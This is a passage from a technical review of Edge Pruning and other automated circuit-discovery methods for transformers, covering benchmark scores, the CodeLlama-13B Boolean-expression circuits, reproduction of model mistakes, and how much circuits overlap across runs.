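where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the corrupted prompt's answer, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing has f = 0, and one that matches the full model's logit difference has f = 1. If it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, f is above 1.

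MIB measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combines the results into two scores. With k as the share of edges kept,

CPR = ∫ f dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is 0 when circuits match the full model at every size. If faithfulness (f) were 1.5 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.5, a good score, but CMD would be 0.5, a bad one. Edge Pruning trains circuits to imitate the model, so CMD matches its training objective better than CPR does.

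EAP-IG had the best average on both scores. Plain EAP was often much worse. On IOI in the small model Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for example, its CMD was 0.15, against 0.02 for EAP-IG. Plain EAP is therefore a poor representative of attribution methods in general.

Mueller and colleagues tested Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), another method that learns edge masks, but not Edge Pruning itself. On IOI, UGS had a CMD of 0.03 in both GPT-2 and Qwen, about the same as EAP-IG. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen, its CMD was 0.20, compared with 0.08 for EAP-IG. UGS needed too much memory to run on the larger models, which have 2 and 8 billion parameters.

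MIB also has a harder version of the Tracr test, which uses a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to do IOI through a known circuit. UGS scored 0.74 at telling the circuit's edges from the others, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81, so training masks together doesn't guarantee a better result.

MIB gives little weight to the very sparse circuits that Edge Pruning is designed to find, though. Circuits with at most 5% of the edges account for only about 5% of the range its scores cover. A method that recovered nothing with 2% of the edges or fewer, and everything with 5% or more, would still have a CMD of about 0.03, which is what plain EAP scored on IOI in GPT-2. EAP's score is therefore compatible with its very high KL divergence at 96.6% sparsity, and MIB's scores don't show whether learned masks beat EAP-IG at 97% or 99%.

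### Starting from attribution scores

Edge Pruning entered the benchmark later in 2025, combined with EAP-IG. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) used EAP-IG scores to set the masks' starting values, then trained the masks for 1,000 steps. The shared task was a competition based on MIB, with a private test set.

| | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice | Average |
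|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPR, EAP-IG | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| CPR, with Edge Pruning | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| CMD, EAP-IG | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| CMD, with Edge Pruning | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Average CPR rose from 1.59 to 1.75, but almost all of the gain came from IOI in GPT-2. CMD got slightly worse in all three cases. This is the opposite of what Edge Pruning's training objective would suggest. The tuning may explain it, because Mondorf and colleagues chose settings for each model and task by minimising CMD minus CPR. CPR varies much more than CMD, so this mostly favours settings with a high CPR.

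The gain may not come entirely from the masks. A mask between 0 and 1 doesn't show whether an edge helps or hurts the right answer, which matters for CPR, so Mondorf and colleagues had to add signs. They reused the signs from EAP-IG for Qwen, but for GPT-2, where CPR improved, they computed new ones from gradients after training. The benchmark also doesn't suit Edge Pruning very well, because training targets one circuit size while the scores cover the whole range of sizes.

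Mondorf and colleagues got their best result, a CPR of 1.83 and a CMD of 0.03, by averaging the scores from this version of Edge Pruning with those of three attribution methods. Without Edge Pruning, the three attribution methods averaged a CPR of 1.59, so Edge Pruning contributed to the result.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' report, found no clear winner because the best method depended on the measure. Another team kept EAP-IG's scores and improved only how it chose edges from them, for instance by dropping edges whose sign was unstable. Its CMD results were especially strong. Arad and colleagues did not compare how much computing each method needed.

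Attribution can also make Edge Pruning faster. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* presents HAP, which uses EAP to discard the least promising edges and then runs Edge Pruning on the rest. On IOI in GPT-2 small, at about 94% sparsity, HAP cut the runtime by 46%, from 2,921 to 1,579 seconds. The KL divergence was practically unchanged (0.188 instead of 0.190), and accuracy fell slightly, from 0.772 to 0.759.

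EAP might discard an edge that matters only in combination with others. HAP reduces this risk by setting a very low threshold for the first stage. In IOI, some heads stop later heads from copying the repeated name. EAP alone lost some of these heads at high sparsity because their individual scores were low, but HAP kept them. HAP's experiments cover only this one task and model, so the saving has not yet been shown on large models, where it would matter most.

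### OpenAI's node masks

Learned masks did much better than attribution in an OpenAI study, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. Their masks cover nodes, each of which is a single neuron or a single channel that an attention head or the residual stream uses. These nodes are much finer than those in Edge Pruning.

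Gao and colleagues found that learned masks gave much smaller circuits than choosing nodes by gradient attribution, at every level of performance they tried. This supports the general case for training masks together, but they compared the masks with a simple attribution baseline, not with EAP-IG. Tuning also took a lot of compute, with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

Gao and colleagues' masks also work differently from Edge Pruning's. Each mask is exactly 0 or 1 during training, and a smooth approximation supplies the gradient. They also tried hard concrete masks, the kind Edge Pruning uses, but couldn't get better results than with their own method. They masked nodes because this was computationally simpler, but write that pruning edges directly would be ideal.

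Gao and colleagues' best-known result is that circuits are roughly 16 times smaller in weight-sparse models than in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. They pruned both kinds of model with learned masks, so the reduction comes from how they trained the models, and Edge Pruning couldn't achieve it on an existing model just by choosing edges better.

Gao and colleagues also question using interchange ablation to judge circuits, so they instead replaced removed nodes with their average activation over the training data. In early experiments, they found that interchange ablation made good scores much easier to get but gave unsatisfying circuits. For example, in one task the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a circuit can score well without the part of the model that copies the name to where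 it is needed.

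## The CodeLlama-13B circuits and what a pruned circuit explains

Bhaskar and colleagues used CodeLlama-13B to ask whether a model solves a task the same way when the prompt explains the task as when it only shows examples. In 2024, CodeLlama-13B was over 100 times the size of the models on which researchers usually ran automated circuit discovery.

The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", which is False. One prompt included an instruction to evaluate the expression as "True" or "False". The other, a few-shot prompt, had no instruction but showed three solved expressions before the new one. Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit for each prompt, then tested both circuits and their intersection, the 653 edges they share, with each prompt. Exact match is the share of examples on which a circuit gives the same answer as the full model.

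| | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Exact match, instruction | Exact match, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Few-shot circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Intersection | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

With its own prompt, each circuit came within 3 points of the full model's accuracy while using less than 0.04% of the edges. The circuits may be larger than reported, because the counts probably omit the 4,841 edges from the embedding. If the runs exempted those edges from pruning, the instruction circuit used about 5,900 edges, or 0.15% of the model's edges.

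Every score in the table is a multiple of 0.25 points, so Bhaskar and colleagues probably used 400 of their 3,070 test examples. (No whole number out of 3,070 rounds to 82.00%.) With so few examples, a gap of two or three points could be chance.

### The argument for a shared mechanism

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism explains a large part of the model's performance with both prompts. Their argument goes roughly like this:

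1. Each circuit is a good account of the model with its own prompt, because it is nearly as accurate.
2. The circuits share 653 edges, which is 62.7% of the smaller circuit and far more than chance would produce.
3. Each circuit also works with the other prompt.
4. The shared edges can do much of the task by themselves.
5. So the model relies largely on the same mechanism in both cases.

They add that the shared edges can't be the whole mechanism, because the intersection is less accurate than the circuit for either prompt.

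Chance is a weak baseline for the second step. Random sets of 1,041 and 1,464 edges would share 1,041 × 1,464 / 3,872,820 ≈ 0.39 edges on average, and the real overlap is about 1,660 times as large (Bhaskar and colleagues report over 1,700). But both circuits have to process the same kinds of tokens and produce the same two words, so they would probably share many edges even if the model computed its answers in different ways.

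Knowing how much two circuits overlap when only the random seed differs would be more useful. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by pruning GPT-2 small with 12 seeds for each of three tasks. The circuits' sparsity and KL divergence hardly varied, but their edges did. The intersection-over-union of two circuits (the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them) was generally between 0.5 and 0.7, so two circuits of equal size shared about 67% to 82% of their edges.

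For the CodeLlama circuits, the IoU is 653 / (1,041 + 1,464 − 653) = 653 / 1,852, or about 0.35. This is lower than in GPT-2, but the two results are not directly comparable. The CodeLlama circuits differ in size, which alone limits their IoU to 0.71, and repeated runs may agree less in a much larger model. With only one seed per prompt, we can't tell how much of the difference between the circuits comes from the prompts and how much from the seeds. A second run with the same prompt and a different seed would have given a proper baseline.

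The cross-tests are better evidence than the overlap because they measure how well each circuit works with the other's prompt. With the instruction prompt, the few-shot circuit was only 3.5 points less accurate than the instruction circuit. With the few-shot prompt, the instruction circuit was 12.75 points less accurate than the few-shot circuit. So the few-shot circuit contains most of what is needed for the instruction prompt, while the instruction circuit contains less of what is needed for the few-shot prompt. The few-shot circuit is also 41% larger, which may explain part of this difference.

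The intersection's accuracies of 72.5% and 68.25% are harder to judge. Bhaskar and colleagues call its performance significantly above chance, but always giving the more common answer would also beat 50% unless the test set is balanced.

The circuits may also leave out most of the parts of the model that identify the task. The corrupted prompt probably changed only the expression at the end. If so, all activations at the instruction and the solved examples were identical in both runs, because a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. Interchange ablation has no effect when it swaps identical activations, so most of the parts that identify the task could be left out without changing the circuit's output.

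Both circuits would then mostly contain the components that evaluate an expression, and it would be unsurprising if the model used the same ones with both prompts. It would still be unclear whether the model recognises a task from an instruction in the same way as from examples.

### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

The first step of the argument relies on accuracy, but a circuit can be as accurate as the model and still fail on different examples. The exact-match scores make it possible to check this. Suppose every answer is either True or False. Then whenever the model and the circuit disagree, exactly one of them is right. Write m for the percentage of examples where only the model is right, and c for the percentage where only the circuit is right. For the instruction circuit with its own prompt,

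m + c = 100 − 90 = 10

m − c = 82 − 79.25 = 2.75

so m = 6.375 and c = 3.625. The circuit therefore answers correctly on about 3.6 points of the 18 that the model gets wrong. It repeats the other 14.4 points, or 80% of the model's mistakes, and 92% of the model's correct answers. For the few-shot circuit with its own prompt, the same sum gives 69% of the mistakes and 94% of the correct answers. If some answers were neither True nor False, the circuits repeated fewer of the mistakes than this.

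In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured repeated mistakes directly. They ran the published Edge Pruning code on IOI in GPT-2 small with three seeds. For each seed, they chose the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's logit difference, on a scale where the fully ablated model scores zero. These circuits had only 256 to 268 edges.

Zhang and colleagues looked only at which of the two names each circuit preferred. Of the ablations they tried, the closest to Edge Pruning's own takes its replacement values from a prompt with three different names. With this ablation, the circuits reproduced 93.7% of the model's correct answers but only 17.6% of its mistakes. They reproduced even fewer mistakes when the replacement values were average activations (11.4%) or learned constants (15.2%).

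The circuits' small size may be part of the reason. An EAP-IG circuit repeated 51.4% of the mistakes, but it had 6,498 edges, about 24 times as many. Zhang and colleagues also turned off the separate node penalty, which Bhaskar and colleagues probably used in their GPT-2 runs, so Edge Pruning may be able to find better circuits than these.

Another possible reason is that GPT-2 small makes only 884 mistakes in 100,000 IOI test prompts, so copying them does little to reduce the average KL divergence. But this can't be the full explanation. Zhang and colleagues looked for circuits in Gemma-2 2B using science questions, 38% of which the model got wrong. An EAP-IG circuit with 1% of the edges repeated 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its mistakes.

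Near-ties, which any small disturbance would flip, explain only a little of why the circuits repeat the model's mistakes less often than its correct answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the mistakes with correct answers on which the model was about equally unsure. The Edge Pruning circuits repeated 84.3% of those correct answers and 17.3% of the mistakes.

The manual IOI circuit explained how GPT-2 gets IOI right but left out much of what makes it go wrong. Zhang and colleagues traced some of the missing computation. When they added 63 combinations of attention head and token position to the circuit, the share of GPT-2's mistakes that it repeated rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Part of the missing computation depended on the object in the sentence. In a prompt ending "Courtney gave a bone to", for example, the word "bone" can affect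 which name the model picks. When they replaced the information from the object with that from "snack", the enlarged circuit switched back to the right name in 107 of the 137 mistakes that the additions had caused it to repeat.

The CodeLlama circuits look much better, reproducing 69% to 80% of the model's mistakes. CodeLlama makes far more mistakes on its task, so matching them mattered more in training. But if the model is biased towards "True" or "False", a circuit with the same bias could repeat many of its mistakes without containing the rest of the computation behind them.

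### Several circuits for one task

Even a circuit that closely matches the model may be one of many. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative circuits. They mostly used DiscoGP, another method that learns edge masks, and added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. In GPT-2, they found two IOI circuits with 100% accuracy, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. The circuits shared only 96 edges, for an IoU of 0.041. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

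This result doesn't carry over directly to Edge Pruning, because in these experiments Chen and colleagues set the removed edges to zero, which allows circuits that work very differently from the model. Their smallest IOI circuit has three edges and is 86.7% accurate. It runs from the embedding to the first MLP, then to the value of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

The head's query and key receive no input, so it should attend equally to every token so far. Zhang and colleagues list this head among those that make a name less likely when they attend to that name. The circuit probably works because the head lowers a name's score each time the name appears, which makes the repeated name less likely than the other. This usually gives the right answer in IOI, but it is much simpler than the mechanism researchers found by hand in the full model.

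Chen and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning itself, with interchange ablation and different seeds. With the usual KL divergence objective, the IOI circuits had about 500 edges on average, and 226 edges appeared in all of them. The lowest IoU between two circuits was 0.34. When they trained the masks only to give the right answer, the circuits had 320 edges on average, and just 35 edges appeared in all of them. The lowest IoU fell to 0.064, although accuracy was slightly higher (98.7% instead of 97.0%).

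Chen and colleagues argue that the KL objective makes Edge Pruning seem more stable than it is, because it keeps edges that matter for the rest of the output but not for the task. But keeping those edges can also be a reason to prefer KL divergence. Fewer sets of edges can reproduce the model's probabilities than can produce the right answer, and reproducing the probabilities is closer to the aim of explaining the model. Even with KL divergence, the circuits from two runs on the same task can overlap as little as the CodeLlama circuits found with different prompts.

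Circuits with low overlap may still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues used interchange ablation to extract their 75 ACDC circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and they varied how common the tokens were.

In the largest model, circuits from repeated runs with equally common tokens had an average IoU of 0.39, compared with 0.37 for circuits for tokens of different frequencies. Yet the circuits were interchangeable in practice. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on the data from a repeated run, its accuracy averaged between 99% and 102% of its accuracy on its own data, depending on the model. Their tests detected separate mechanisms in small transformers they had trained to follow two different rules, so the method can find real differences.

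Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test Edge Pruning, whose circuits may vary less than those of a greedy search. Still, their results are a good reason to trust the CodeLlama cross-tests more than the overlap between the two circuits. With the instruction prompt, the few-shot circuit reached 96% of the instruction circuit's accuracy, but with the few-shot prompt, the instruction circuit reached only 85% of the few-shot circuit's accuracy. These results are consistent with the two circuits sharing most of a mechanism, with something extra for the few-shot prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. For CodeLlama-13B, each repeat would take about 1,120 GPU-hours.

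### From edges to an explanation

A list of 1,041 edges does not by itself explain how the model evaluates an expression, and Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only two attention heads in the few-shot circuit. In an expression "a or b", head 16 in layer 8 attends from "or" to the token before it, which is a. Head 24 in layer 10 attends from b back to "or", and an edge in the circuit carries the first head's output into the second head's value input. Information about a and the operator can therefore reach the position of b, and together with b this is enough to evaluate the expression.

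The same pattern appears when a is a longer expression in brackets. In "((True or False) and True) or False", the first head attends from the last "or" to the closing bracket before it. Bhaskar and colleagues conjecture that the model predicts the value of the bracketed part, continues with that prediction, and checks it later, which would let it work on several levels of an expression at once.

They did not test the conjecture. A simpler possibility is that the model works out the bracketed part in the first eight layers and stores the result at the closing bracket, so it doesn't need to guess. Attention patterns can't settle this, because they show where a head reads from but not what it reads. Changing the stored value at the bracket and observing the later layers would be a better test.

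Any such interpretation also assumes that edges play the same role in the circuit as in the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues checked this for one GPT-2 circuit on each of their four tasks. They removed each of the circuit's edges in turn, once from the full model and once from the circuit, and measured the KL divergence from the intact model each time. Edges that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit, and the two effects were nearly linearly related.

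Some edges had no effect in the full model but a small one in the circuit, perhaps because the circuit lacked the model's backup components. The check covers only edges in the circuit, so it can't reveal important edges that pruning left out. Bhaskar and colleagues advise confirming any finding on the full model.

"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" also warns that a circuit could match the model's output perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes it. It cites a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues on a related problem. When researchers change a model's activations along a chosen direction, the change can have the expected effect on the output by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. This makes the direction look more important than it is.

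In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) used Edge Pruning to argue for separate mechanisms instead of a shared one. They trained a small transformer to predict several sequences of vectors, cut into pieces and mixed together. A label before each piece shows which sequence it belongs to, so when a label returns, the model has to resume that sequence. Giving the model the wrong label ruined its first prediction but barely affected the later ones. This suggests the model uses the label for the first prediction and then relies mainly on the values it has just seen.

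Daniels and colleagues then used a modified version of Edge Pruning to find one circuit for the first prediction and another for the second. The circuits had 200 and 40 edges out of 32,936, with none in common. The lack of overlap means little by itself, since random sets of edges of those sizes would usually not overlap either. Daniels and colleagues also trained the masks on prediction error instead of KL divergence, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that training on the task alone can greatly reduce overlap.

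The cross-test is more convincing. The circuit for the first prediction had a squared error of 0.01 on that prediction and 0.64 on the second. The circuit for the second prediction had a squared error of 0.02 on that prediction and 0.32 on the first. These figures come from a single arrangement of sequences, but they are consistent with the wrong-label experiment, which didn't involve pruning.
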